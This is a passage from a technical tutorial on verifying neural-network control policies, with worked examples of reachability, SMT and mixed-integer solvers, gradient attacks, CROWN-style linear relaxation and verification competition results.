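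The mistake may come from the two conventions for Y. Liu and colleagues define Y as the set of desired outputs and test whether it contains the exact reachable set. The survey's definition uses the same containment test, but its Y is the unsafe set.

For a policy that scores several actions, the method should bound the differences between scores as well as the scores. Suppose the braking score lies between 2 and 5 and the coasting score between 1 and 4. If the coasting score is always exactly one less than the braking score, the policy always brakes, but the two ranges alone can't show this because they overlap. Everett's formulation, written for classifiers, minimises the difference between the expected output's score and each competitor's score, and accepts the claim if every minimum is positive. Three actions therefore require two minimisations. This helps most with zonotopes and stars,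 because they retain the dependence between scores that boxes lose.

### Splitting the input set

When the answer is "unknown", the method can use branch and bound and cut X into smaller boxes, on which the impossible combinations that intervals allow are less extreme. How much a cut helps depends on the input. For the toy network with c = 3.2, the intervals give:

| Split | Lower bound on one half | Lower bound on the other half | Result |
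|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 (whole square) | | unknown |
| At x2 = 0 | 0.2 (x2 negative) | 0.2 (x2 positive) | safe |
| At x1 = 0 | 1.2 (x1 negative) | −0.8 (x1 positive) | unknown |

Cutting once at x2 = 0 is enough, because on the half with positive x2 the first unit can reach 2 but the second can reach only 1. If the method cuts at x1 = 0 instead, the half with positive x1 has the same bound as the whole square. The method then has to cut that half at x2 = 0 to obtain 0.2 on both quarters, so it computes five enclosures in total instead of three.

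x1 looks like the natural choice, since it has the stronger influence on the margin. Raising x1 by 0.1 can lower the margin by 0.2, while the same change in x2 alters it by at most 0.1. A rule that cuts the input with the steepest effect would therefore choose x1. But the looseness comes from x2, which enters the two units with opposite signs. What matters is how much of the gap between the bound and the true minimum an input causes, and the gradient alone doesn't measure this.

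Everett's tutorial describes several ways to split X. One cuts X into a uniform grid, another uses gradients to select which pieces to split, and a third uses sensitivities from an optimisation problem to select which input to cut along. A simple alternative is to try a cut along every input and keep the one whose worse half has the best bound. This requires computing two enclosures per input, or ten for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but in the toy example it finds the right cut immediately (its worse half has a bound of 0.2, against −0.8 for the other cut).

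Skipping splits that cannot tighten the overall bounds also helps. The simulation-guided method in Everett's tutorial first runs the network on random inputs to find outputs that certainly occur. It then stops splitting any piece whose enclosure already lies within the range of those outputs. A later version also chooses which piece to refine next, instead of taking whichever is on top of the stack, and gets tighter bounds with the same computation.

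CORA's developers add a procedure that uses Y to shrink X. With c = 2.5, for example, one zonotope pass over the toy network gives a lower bound of −0.5, which proves nothing by itself. But the formula for the sum of the two units shows that the margin can be zero or less only if

x1 + 1 + (ε1 + ε2)/2 ≥ 2.5

The ε terms contribute at most 1, so an unsafe point would need x1 to be at least 0.5. Three quarters of the square are therefore safe without any cuts. A second pass over the remaining quarter gives a lower bound of 0.1, which completes the proof.

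### Where the method suits, and how a poor fit shows

Reachability is a good choice for policies with few inputs, when the uncertainty about the state has a known bound and the claim must hold for every state within it. Marzari and colleagues recommend it for uncertainty from sensor noise or state estimation, on the grounds that it gives guarantees over regions instead of individual counterexamples. This slightly overstates the difference, because an exact solver that finds no counterexample in X has proved the same claim for the whole region. Unlike such a solver, reachability also gives the range of the outputs. If a policy outputs a steering angle, for instance, an engineer can see how far noise might move it. Closed-loop methods need such a range at every step.

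The proof assumes a bound on the noise, but many sensor models use a normal distribution, which has no maximum error. Suppose that X extends three standard deviations in each direction for five independent inputs. Then about 1.3% of readings (1 − 0.9973^5) fall outside X, where the proof does not apply. A policy that makes ten decisions per second receives such a reading roughly every seven seconds. A wider X covers more readings, but it makes the proof harder and may include inputs on which the policy actually fails.

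The number of inputs is the most important limit, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with it. Several image benchmarks in Ladner and colleagues' report have 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each input once would produce more than 10^924 boxes. Well-chosen cuts help, but Marzari and colleagues note that the number of verification calls is still exponential in the worst case.

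Camera images are also difficult because a small camera movement changes thousands of pixels together in a way that no box describes well. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) avoids this problem for a robot policy by starting from a set in the network's compressed internal representation and enclosing the resulting actions in a zonotope. Calibration on sampled data then links the result to actual camera positions, so the guarantee is probabilistic and applies to camera positions from the distribution used for calibration.

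Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) give an idea of how small the radius may have to be for reinforcement learning policies with few inputs. In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, they repeatedly compute the least noise that could change the policy's action, and search for the unsafe trajectory that requires the least noise overall. In CartPole, LunarLander, an aircraft rejoin task and a collision avoidance system based on ACAS Xu, they find unsafe trajectories with deviations of less than 1% of the sensor noise range. At that radius, even a perfectly precise method could not prove that these policies keep the same action in every state.

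*VESPA* (2026) measures how many proofs fail because of over-approximation. Its policies are trees, not neural networks, and its claims cover whole trajectories, so the figures are only a rough guide to the one-decision problem. In one task, the researchers divided the starting states into 1,024 regions, tried to verify six policies on each region, and simulated 1,024 episodes from every region for comparison. Over-approximation could have affected only 39 of the 6,144 results (0.6%), and at most 18 for any one policy. In a second task, over-approximation mattered more. When the researchers split the part of the starting set that led to the first violation into 16 boxes, they could verify all 16 beyond the step where the original proof had failed, for at least some policies.

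With a poor fit, the share of "unknown" answers usually rises quickly with the radius. The toy network with c = 3.2 is again an example, if we allow noise to push its readings slightly beyond the scale. For states spread evenly over the square, the policy is safe on all readings within radius r of each state whenever r is below 0.6. Intervals without splitting prove this for all of the states at r = 0.3, but for only 90% at r = 0.4 and 80% at r = 0.5. The unproven states are those with the closest obstacles, where a collision is most likely, and an overall figure of 80% would hide this.

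A rising share of "unknown" answers can also mean that the policy is unsafe at the larger radius. To tell whether this or a loose enclosure is the cause, a user can search the unsettled boxes for counterexamples and then cut each remaining box in two. If most of the halves are proved safe, the enclosure was too loose, and more splitting or a tighter set type will probably complete the proof. If the number of unsettled boxes roughly doubles with each round of cuts and no counterexample appears, splitting the inputs is not helping. The user can then try cutting along a different input or using a method that splits on the network's units.

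## Finding concrete failures: satisfiability solvers and cheaper searches

To repair a policy, a developer needs an input that leads to a wrong action, which an "unknown" answer doesn't provide. A solver looks for one by treating the whole network as a system of constraints, and it either finds such an input or proves that none exists. Random sampling and gradient attacks run the network on many inputs instead. They need far less computation, but if they don't find a failure, one may still exist.

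### The network as a system of constraints

To build the system, the tool introduces a variable for every value in the network. For each ReLU unit, z stands for the value that enters it and a for the value that leaves it. The toy network with c = 1.5 becomes:

```
-1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,   -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1         (input set X)
z1 = x1 + x2,   z2 = x1 - x2        (weighted sums)
a1 = ReLU(z1),  a2 = ReLU(z2)       (units)
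m = 1.5 - a1 - a2                   (margin)
m ≤ 0                               (unsafe output set Y)
```

Any assignment that satisfies all five lines contains a counterexample, and if none exists, the policy is safe on X. Marzari and colleagues call methods that solve these systems SAT-based, after the satisfiability problem in logic. Pure SAT solvers handle only true-or-false variables, so neural network verifiers use either satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logic with arithmetic, or mixed-integer programming.

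Only the third line is not linear, and it becomes linear once the solver fixes which units are active. The toy network has four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | A violation requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 ≥ 1.5 | none |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | (0.7, 0.9), m = −0.1 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 ≥ 1.5 | (0.7, −0.9), m = −0.1 |
| active | active | 2·x1 ≥ 1.5 | (1, 0), m = −0.5 |

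A search that starts with both units active finishes immediately, while one that starts with both inactive has to try another case. With 300 units, there are too many cases to check them all, so the solvers differ mainly in how they avoid doing so.

### Repairing one unit at a time: Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It begins by ignoring the link between z and a, then repairs the units that break the ReLU rule. On the toy network, a run could go like this:

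1. All variables except the margin start at 0, so the margin is 1.5, but it must be 0 or less. The solver raises a1 to 1.5, which brings the margin down to 0.
2. Now a1 is 1.5 while z1 is still 0, which breaks the rule for the first unit. The solver raises z1 to 1.5 by setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. This also changes z2 to 0.5.
3. Now a2 is 0, but ReLU(0.5) is 0.5. The solver raises a2 to 0.5, and the margin falls to −0.5, which is still allowed.

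Every constraint now holds, so (1, 0.5) is a counterexample, and the solver found it without splitting into cases. Reluplex splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only if repairs to that unit keep failing.

Marabou is the successor to Reluplex, and version 2.0 appeared in 2024. It keeps a simplex solver at its core but first computes bounds on every unit, much as a reachability method does, which fixes many units as active or inactive before the search begins. It can also add up how far all the units are from satisfying the ReLU constraint and minimise the total, instead of repairing units one by one. If the total reaches zero, the solver has a counterexample. Marabou also accepts sigmoid and softmax functions, but these have no linear pieces, so splitting can't reduce them to a finite number of exact cases.

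### An on/off variable for every unit: mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming expresses the ReLU rule with a switch. Suppose that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a variable δ that must be either 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·δ,  a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the constraints force a to equal z. If δ is 0, they force a to be 0 and z to be 0 or less. A general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi can then search for any violation, or minimise the margin to find the worst counterexample in X instead of the first.

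The optimiser starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. For the toy network, this produces the same triangle around each ReLU that a single star uses. With c = 1.5, the lowest margin under this relaxation is −1.5, and (1, 0) is one of the points where it occurs. The network never produces a margin that low, but running it on (1, 0) gives −0.5, so the input is still a counterexample.

With c = 2.5, the relaxation gives −0.5 at the same point, but the network's actual margin there is 0.5. The optimiser now has to branch on the switches:

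| Units fixed so far | Lowest margin under the relaxation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | undecided |
| First inactive | 0.5 | no violation |
| First active | −0.5 | undecided |
| First active, second inactive | 0.5 | no violation |
| Both active | 0.5 | no violation |

After five linear programs, no case remains in which the margin could be zero or less. "No solution" therefore means that the margin is positive at every point of the square.

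Tight bounds on z make the encoding much easier to solve. If X contains only points with x1 at least 0.9 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, both units are always active, and the problem needs no switches. This is why α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds on the inner layers before it calls its mixed-integer solver.

### Learning from dead ends: NeuralSAT

Branching can reach the same contradiction in many parts of the search. NeuralSAT avoids this with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solving. It assigns a state to one unit, infers which other states follow, and uses bounds to check whether a violation is still possible. If not, it identifies the choices that led to the contradiction, records that they cannot all hold, and goes back to change one of them.

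In the toy network with c = 1.5, the solver might first try both units as inactive. The margin is then 1.5, so the solver records the clause "the first unit or the second unit is active". If it later sets the first unit to inactive, it can conclude at once that the second must be active. The clause holds at any counterexample but not at every input, since both units are inactive on a quarter of the square.

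Short clauses help the most. In a network with 300 units, a clause about three of them rules out an eighth of all combinations, including many that the search has not reached. A clause about 40 rules out only about one in a trillion. According to its developers, NeuralSAT also needs no parameter tuning, unlike many other tools, so it is a convenient first solver for newcomers.

### Sampling and gradient attacks

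Random sampling works well when failures are common. About 14% of the toy network's inputs violate the property with c = 1.5, so the probability that 20 random samples all miss them is 0.86^20, or about 5%. If only one input in a million failed, 10,000 samples would have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. Three million samples would raise this chance to 95%, and running that many is still practical for a small policy. A network with nine inputs, two layers of 16 units and three outputs needs fewer than 500 multiplications per input, so a laptop can run three million samples in seconds.

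Some failures occupy no volume in the input space, so uniform random sampling will practically never find them. The SAT ReLU benchmark in the annual competition encodes logic puzzles as networks, and only inputs made up entirely of zeros and ones can count as violations. Half of its 100 instances have a counterexample. SobolBox has a separate mode for such problems that rounds its samples before testing them.

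A gradient attack starts at some point in X and calculates how the margin changes with each input. It then moves every input a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, brings any input that leaves X back to the edge, and repeats the process from the new point. In the toy network, the margin is 1.1 at a starting point of (0.2, 0.1). Both units are active, so the margin depends only on x1, and six steps of 0.1 take the attack to (0.8, 0.1), where the margin is −0.1.

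The starting point can decide whether an attack succeeds. In most software, an attack from the centre of the square never moves, because both units receive exactly 0 and the software sets the ReLU's slope there to zero. An attack also never moves if it starts in the quarter of the square where both units are inactive, because the margin is flat there. An attack from anywhere else finds a counterexample if it has enough steps. Five random starts all land in the flat quarter only about 0.1% of the time, so several short attacks are better than one long attack from the centre.

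### 780 policies for a small robot

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues used Marabou to choose between policies for a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. The network has the size given above. Its inputs are seven laser distance readings, taken 30° apart, and the angle and distance to the target. The robot can move 5 cm forward or turn 30° left or right. The researchers trained policies with DDQN (a form of deep Q-learning), Reinforce and PPO, and kept 260 from each algorithm, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training.

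They checked every policy against six properties. Three concern a single decision: the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is within 18.5 cm straight ahead, to the front left or front right, and the other beams show room to turn. The other three concern endless turning on the spot, either alternating between right and left or in full circles.

The loop properties need several copies of the network in one query, along with constraints that link each set of readings to the next. Amir and colleagues simplified this by making the turning angle equal to the spacing of the beams, so each turn shifts six of the seven readings by one position and adds one new reading. A right turn followed by a left turn restores all the original readings. A deterministic policy will then repeat the two turns forever, so a query about two steps can detect an infinite loop.

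Each cell gives the number of policies, out of 260, for which Marabou found a violation:

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle at front left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Obstacle at front right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating right and left | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circles to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full circles to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

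Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two policies with no violations were both trained with PPO. The researchers also ran policies on a physical robot and confirmed that the ones their method had flagged were flawed. The pattern of violations can also help with debugging. Of the 125 circling violations among Reinforce policies, 120 were to the right, which suggests that those policies learned a bias.

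Running time rises quickly with the number of ReLU units in a query. Collision queries, with 32 units, usually took seconds, and two-step queries, with 64, usually took minutes. Circle queries, which chain 12 copies of the network for a total of 384 units, usually took hours. About 29% of them hit the 12-hour limit, so the numbers for circles in the table are minimums.

The collision counts are also minimums, because Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the score for "forward" exceeded the others by a set margin. They chose a margin larger than the gap between the best and second-best scores in 75% of sampled decisions. The robot, however, takes the highest-scoring action however small its lead. "No solution" therefore rules out only violations that exceed the margin, and the two surviving policies might still drive into an obstacle when "forward" leads by less. A proof for the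 deployed policy would require running the query again without the margin.

The study also compared Marabou with a gradient attack on the 2,340 collision queries. The attack found 1,421 violations and Marabou found 2,126. Of the 919 queries on which the attack failed, 705 had a counterexample, so treating a failed attack as evidence of safety would have been wrong about 77% of the time. Marabou proved the other 214 safe (apart from narrow leads), which no attack could have done.

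However, the attack was weak because it ran only once per query, from the centre of X, for 40 steps of 0.01. If each step moves an input by at most 0.01, as is usual for this kind of attack, the target angle could only reach values between 0.1 and 0.9 of its full range. For comparison, the designers of an image benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues removed easy cases using attacks with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. Random restarts would probably have narrowed the gap in the navigation study, but it is unclear by how much.

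### Can the robot reach the counterexample?

A solver searches everything in X, including states that the robot may never meet. Amir and colleagues argue that a robot without a map can encounter any arrangement of obstacles, and therefore any combination of readings, but whether this is true depends on the rooms it works in. Their query about an obstacle straight ahead requires the central beam to read between 13.5 and 18.5 cm and all other beams to read at least 20 cm. If the robot faces a flat wall at distance d, the beams next to the central one read d / cos 30°, which reaches 20 cm only when d is at least 17.3 cm. For most of the query's range, the obstacle must therefore be something narrow, such as a table leg. Such a counterexample matters in a furnished room but perhaps not in an empty corridor.

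The first check is to place obstacles in a simulator so that they produce the same readings. If no arrangement does, X is too large, and the developer can add constraints that relate neighbouring readings and run the query again. Solvers often return such impossible readings because those based on linear programming tend to pick points on the edge of X, where several inputs take extreme values at once.

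If the scene is possible, the next step is to find out whether the policy ever reaches it. Running the policy from many permitted starting positions may show that it does, but a thousand runs that never come close don't prove that it can't. The developer can get a firmer answer with a backward query, in which the solver searches for any state from which the policy's action leads into a small box around the counterexample. If there is no such state, the robot can only be in that box if it starts there. If there is one, the developer can repeat the query for that earlier state, although each step back adds another copy of the network or another query. Ruling out every route requires the closed-loop methods.

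Even an unreachable counterexample may be worth fixing. Someone can pick up a small robot and put it down anywhere.

### Which search to run first

It makes sense to sample first, then attack from many random starts, and use a solver only on what is left. Sampling takes seconds and also estimates the share of X that fails. If that share is 14%, the policy needs retraining, and a solver would add little. Attacks can find smaller failing regions, provided that the margin slopes down towards them. The solver then either finds a failure that both methods missed or proves that none exists.

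The competition results support this order more than the survey's pairing of falsification with SAT-based solvers. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation tool, reported 1,082 counterexamples and NeuralSAT reported 1,055. In 2026, NeuralSAT found 998, fewer than α,β-CROWN and slightly fewer than SuperSimple, which uses a gradient attack to find counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, 94 of NeuralSAT's results that year were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, compared with one for α,β-CROWN.

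We can't tell from these totals which part of a tool found each counterexample, because tools such as NNV run a quick search first. The totals also depend on the choice of benchmarks. SoundnessBench, for example, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for gradient attacks to find. Finding these calls for a complete search, but the solver doesn't have to be SAT-based.

If the solver runs out of time, a smaller network may help more than a different tool. Amir and colleagues used 16 units per layer instead of the 64 in the design they followed, because the smaller policies were about as accurate and faster to verify. They also checked policies saved at successive stages of training and found that some satisfied a circle property at one stage but violated it later. This happened in 21 cases for DDQN and one for PPO. A developer who retrains a policy to remove one counterexample should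 therefore run all the queries again.

Sometimes nobody can write down Y because the right action is not obvious. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, instead combine two separately trained policies in one query and ask the solver for an input on which their outputs differ by at least a given amount. They raise the amount if the solver finds such an input and lower it if not, until they find the largest disagreement. They then discard the policies that disagree most with the rest. A large disagreement gives the developer a specific state to examine, though it doesn't show which policy is wrong.

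## Checking many states or large networks: linear relaxation and probabilistic bounds

Linear relaxation replaces every ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. The tool can then bound the margin over all of X with little more than matrix multiplication, so the method suits thousands of states or networks too large for an exact solver. The first bound is often too loose to prove anything. Most later research has tried to tighten it, and some newer methods tighten it further by using probabilistic bounds, which are not guaranteed to hold.

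### Two lines for every ReLU

Suppose that the value z entering a unit lies between l and u. Only a unit with l below 0 and u above 0 needs an approximation. The ReLU curves upwards, so it never rises above the straight line between its end points (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

From below, any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do:

ReLU(z) ≥ α·z

This holds because α·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. In the toy network, l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1.

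CROWN, a method that several current tools build on, uses these lines to bound the margin in terms of the inputs, working backward from the output. It starts with the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's units. For a lower bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a linear expression in the values entering that layer. Those values are weighted sums of the previous layer's units, so CROWN can repeat the step until only the inputs are left. It then finds the expression's minimum over a box by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative.

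Both units of the toy network have a weight of −1, so both get their upper lines:

m ≥ c − (x1 + x2)/2 − 1 − (x1 − x2)/2 − 1 = c − 2 − x1

The x2 terms cancel, and the bound is lowest at x1 = 1, where it equals c − 3. With c = 3.2, this proves a margin of at least 0.2 without any split, whereas intervals gave a lower bound of −0.8. With a slope of 0 for the lower lines, CROWN also gives the correct upper bound of 3.2. A zonotope does not, because its lines are parallel.

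In a deeper network, the tool also needs l and u for the units in later layers. Interval arithmetic computes them quickly. A separate backward pass for each unit gives tighter values but takes much more computation.

### Tuning the slopes: α-CROWN

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some give a much tighter one. CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule. α-CROWN starts from slopes set this way and adjusts them all by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that raises the bound. The bound is valid at every step, so the tool can stop whenever it runs out of time.

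Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a small network with two hidden layers as their example. With 40 added to its output, so that it can serve as a margin, it is:

```
z1 = 2·x1 + x2                    z2 = -3·x1 + 4·x2
z3 = 4·ReLU(z1) - 2·ReLU(z2)      z4 = 2·ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)
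m  = 40 - 2·ReLU(z3) + ReLU(z4)
```

Here x1 lies between −2 and 2, and x2 between −1 and 3. Intervals put z1 between −5 and 7, z2 between −10 and 18, and z3 between −36 and 28. Since z4 is never negative, its unit is always active. With all lower slopes at 0, CROWN proceeds as follows:

1. The unit of z3 has a negative weight, so its upper line replaces it, which gives m ≥ 8.5 − 0.875·z3 + z4.
2. Writing z3 and z4 in terms of the first layer turns this into 8.5 − 1.5·ReLU(z1) + 2.75·ReLU(z2).
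3. The unit of z1 gets its upper line and the unit of z2 its lower line, which is 0. The bound becomes 4.125 − 0.875·z1, or 4.125 − 1.75·x1 − 0.875·x2.

Its lowest value, at (2, 3), is −2, so the property stays undecided. Tuning the slopes changes this:

| Method | Upper limit of z3 | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 28 | −16 |
| CROWN, lower slopes at 0 | 28 | −2 |
| CROWN, slopes tuned in the final pass only | 28 | −0.7 |
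| α-CROWN, slopes tuned in every pass | 24.5 | 3.25 |
| Exact values | 22 | 7 |

Most of the gain comes from tighter bounds on the inner layer. A backward pass from z3 with a slope of 0.29 under ReLU(z2) lowers the upper bound on z3 to 24.5, which brings the upper line closer to the ReLU in the final pass. The best slope for the same unit in that final pass is 0.07, so the tool has to keep separate slopes for each value it bounds. According to its developers, α,β-CROWN optimises the bounds on the inner layers and the output jointly.

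### Splitting units: β-CROWN

Slopes don't help with the toy network at c = 2.5. Its lower bound uses only upper lines, which have nothing to tune, and it comes out at −0.5. The tool therefore has to split units. The order is the same as in the mixed-integer search described earlier, but each case now takes a few multiplications instead of a linear program:

| Case | Linear lower bound on the margin | Minimum over the square |
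|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
| First unit inactive | 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 0.5 |
| First unit active | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 |
| First active, second inactive | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| Both active | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |

After two splits, three cases remain, each with a margin of at least 0.5, so the policy is safe on the whole square.

These minimums happen to lie at points that satisfy the conditions of their case, but minimums often don't. For example, if the margin is 0.8 + ReLU(z) − z/2, with z = x1 + x2 on the same square, then it equals 0.8 + z/2 when the unit is active. The minimum of 0.8 + z/2 over the square is −0.2, at (−1, −1), but z is −2 there, so the unit is inactive and the point doesn't belong to the case. Earlier bound-propagation methods could not use the condition z ≥ 0, because it cuts diagonally across the square.

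β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound itself. It subtracts β·z, where β is any number from 0 upwards. For inputs in the active case, z is at least 0, so the subtraction can only lower the expression, and the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the terms in z cancel and the bound becomes 0.8, which is the true minimum. Every split unit gets its own β, and the tool tunes these numbers by gradient ascent along with the slopes. Marzari and colleagues note that this solves a problem equivalent to the linear program with split constraints, while keeping the speed of bound propagation.

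α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are inequalities that the real network always satisfies but the relaxation may violate. In the toy network, the two units never add up to more than 2, although the relaxation allows 3. Adding that inequality at c = 2.5 would raise the bound to 0.5 without any split. The hard part is finding such inequalities in a network with hundreds of units.

All of this runs well on a graphics processor (GPU). The weights are the same for every state and only the limits l and u differ, so a tool can process thousands of states in one batch. For a policy with two hidden layers of 64 units, bounding the whole second layer takes a 64-by-64 table of coefficients per state. For 10,000 states, that is about 41 million numbers, or some 160 MB, well within the 24 GB on the graphics cards that most teams used in the annual competition. A tool can batch the subproblems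 from branch and bound in the same way. A simplex solver is much harder to spread over a GPU because its steps depend on one another.

### What the competition measured

In 2025, seven tools completed the annual competition, whose regular track had 16 benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost, so a team could choose between many processor cores and a GPU. The time limits within each benchmark totaled at most six hours. The best tool on a benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the highest possible total was 1,600.

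| Tool | Hardware | Score | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 1566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | GPU | 1430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | CPU | 1228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | GPU | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | GPU | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | CPU | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | CPU | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

The scores are a better guide than the counts, because one benchmark of small sentence classifiers supplies 1,080 of the 2,699 instances. That benchmark also accounts for 795 of SobolBox's 1,122 claimed proofs, which are unsound. Small differences in score mean little, though. For example, NNV and nnenum swap ranks when the organisers accept counterexamples within a small numerical tolerance.

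The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with α,β-CROWN again in first place, followed by vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck is a new tool that developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines α-CROWN-style slopes with zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. The three tools that ran without a GPU came ninth, eleventh and twelfth. A GPU isn't essential, since PyRAT came third in 2025 on a CPU, but its developers had switched to a GPU by 2026.

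Few of the competition's networks are policies, so the survey's own runtime comparison is more relevant here. Marzari and colleagues plot cumulative running time against the number of properties checked. They find that many tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu, and that bound propagation is faster than the exact solvers only on CartPole, LunarLander and Dubins rejoin. They single out α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, a toolbox written in Julia, for their promising scaling.

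The gap in a cumulative plot should grow if one tool simply needs less time per query. The comparison therefore supports linear relaxation for repeated checks of small policies like these, but not for policies with hundreds of inputs, continuous actions or a different architecture.

### Whether a second tool helps

In the 2025 results, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, so running all the other tools as well could have settled at most 124 more, or 4.6%. All 124 concern image classifiers with at least 784 inputs. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, α,β-CROWN, nnenum and NeuralSAT each settled every instance.

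However, the teams see the benchmarks in advance and tune their tools to them. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, instead ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings, as a new user would. The tests covered 79 image classifiers, with 100 images each, and took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. König concludes that the best verifiers strongly complement each other and that none is best throughout.

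The clearest figures are for networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. VeriNet, which runs on CPUs, settled 556 of 600 instances on handwritten digits and none of 600 on small colour photographs. The two GPU tools that could handle these networks, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, settled 319 of the digit instances and 497 of the photograph instances between them. So no single tool settled more than 816 of the 1,200 instances, while the three together settled at least 1,053, assuming their verdicts are correct. This matters for reinforcement learning because many policies trained with PPO use tanh.

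For most of the ReLU networks, König reports how many instances at least one tool settled and how many all of them settled. For the three GPU tools on the digits, these counts are 2,308 and 948. One weak tool could cause this gap on its own, so it doesn't show that a combination beats the best tool.

König also points out that comparing one query at a time favours GPU tools. A GPU tool uses the whole card for one query, while a CPU tool can run a separate query on each core. With 10,000 states and a 64-core machine, a slower CPU tool running 64 queries at once may finish first. A reasonable plan is to run α,β-CROWN on every state and then try a different kind of tool on the ones it leaves "unknown".

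### Four kinds of scale

The survey recommends relaxation for high-dimensional spaces and for evaluation at a large scale, but "large" can refer to the number of queries, the number of inputs, the number of parameters or the architecture. Linear relaxation handles some of these much better than others. The benchmarks reported by Kaulen and colleagues show the differences, with the last column giving the instances that α,β-CROWN settled:

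| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | fully connected, lattice structure | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| CORA | fully connected | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | convolutional, with skip connections | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
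| ViT | vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for the VGG-16 network, which is by far the largest. But these instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, so X may vary in far fewer directions than the number of inputs suggests. Difficulty depends mostly on how many units X leaves undecided and how wide their ranges are.

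Adding inputs increases the work less than it does for methods that split X. A backward pass has one coefficient per input, so doubling the inputs at most doubles the work in the first layer. But if every input can vary by ε, the bound drops by ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This sum is usually larger with more inputs, which makes the bound looser for the same ε.

Architecture can matter more than size in how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have the same number of inputs as the CIFAR-100 networks and roughly a fortieth of the parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled about the same share of instances, 62.5% for the transformers and 64.5% for the CIFAR-100 networks. The transformers were already simplified versions, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers had replaced one type of normalisation with another that is easier to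 verify. The comparison is only approximate, because both benchmarks exclude instances that a basic CROWN method could prove, and the transformer benchmark also excludes those on which an attack succeeded.

The extra difficulty comes from attention, the part of a transformer that determines how strongly each piece of the input influences the others. It multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, then passes the products through softmax, which takes exponentials and divides them by their sum. A product is harder to relax than a ReLU. If p and q both lie between −1 and 1, their product is −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any linear lower bound is therefore at most −1 at the midpoint (0, 0), where the true product is 0.

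Splitting also helps less with products than with ReLUs. One split makes a ReLU exactly linear, but a product remains curved, and halving the range of p only halves the error at the centre. α,β-CROWN has a branching method for such functions, but no finite number of splits makes the relaxation exact.

A transformer policy is also harder to verify because it usually decides from a history of observations. With eight state variables and the last 20 steps, it has 160 inputs, and X has to be a set of histories. Independent bounds on each reading would admit sequences that no robot could experience, such as an obstacle that jumps back and forth by a metre at every step, so a counterexample may be impossible in practice. Marzari and colleagues list attention layers and variable-length histories as open problems in their survey. A small ReLU network with a short, fixed history is a better choice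 for someone who needs a proof and can choose the architecture.

### Randomized smoothing: a guarantee for a different policy

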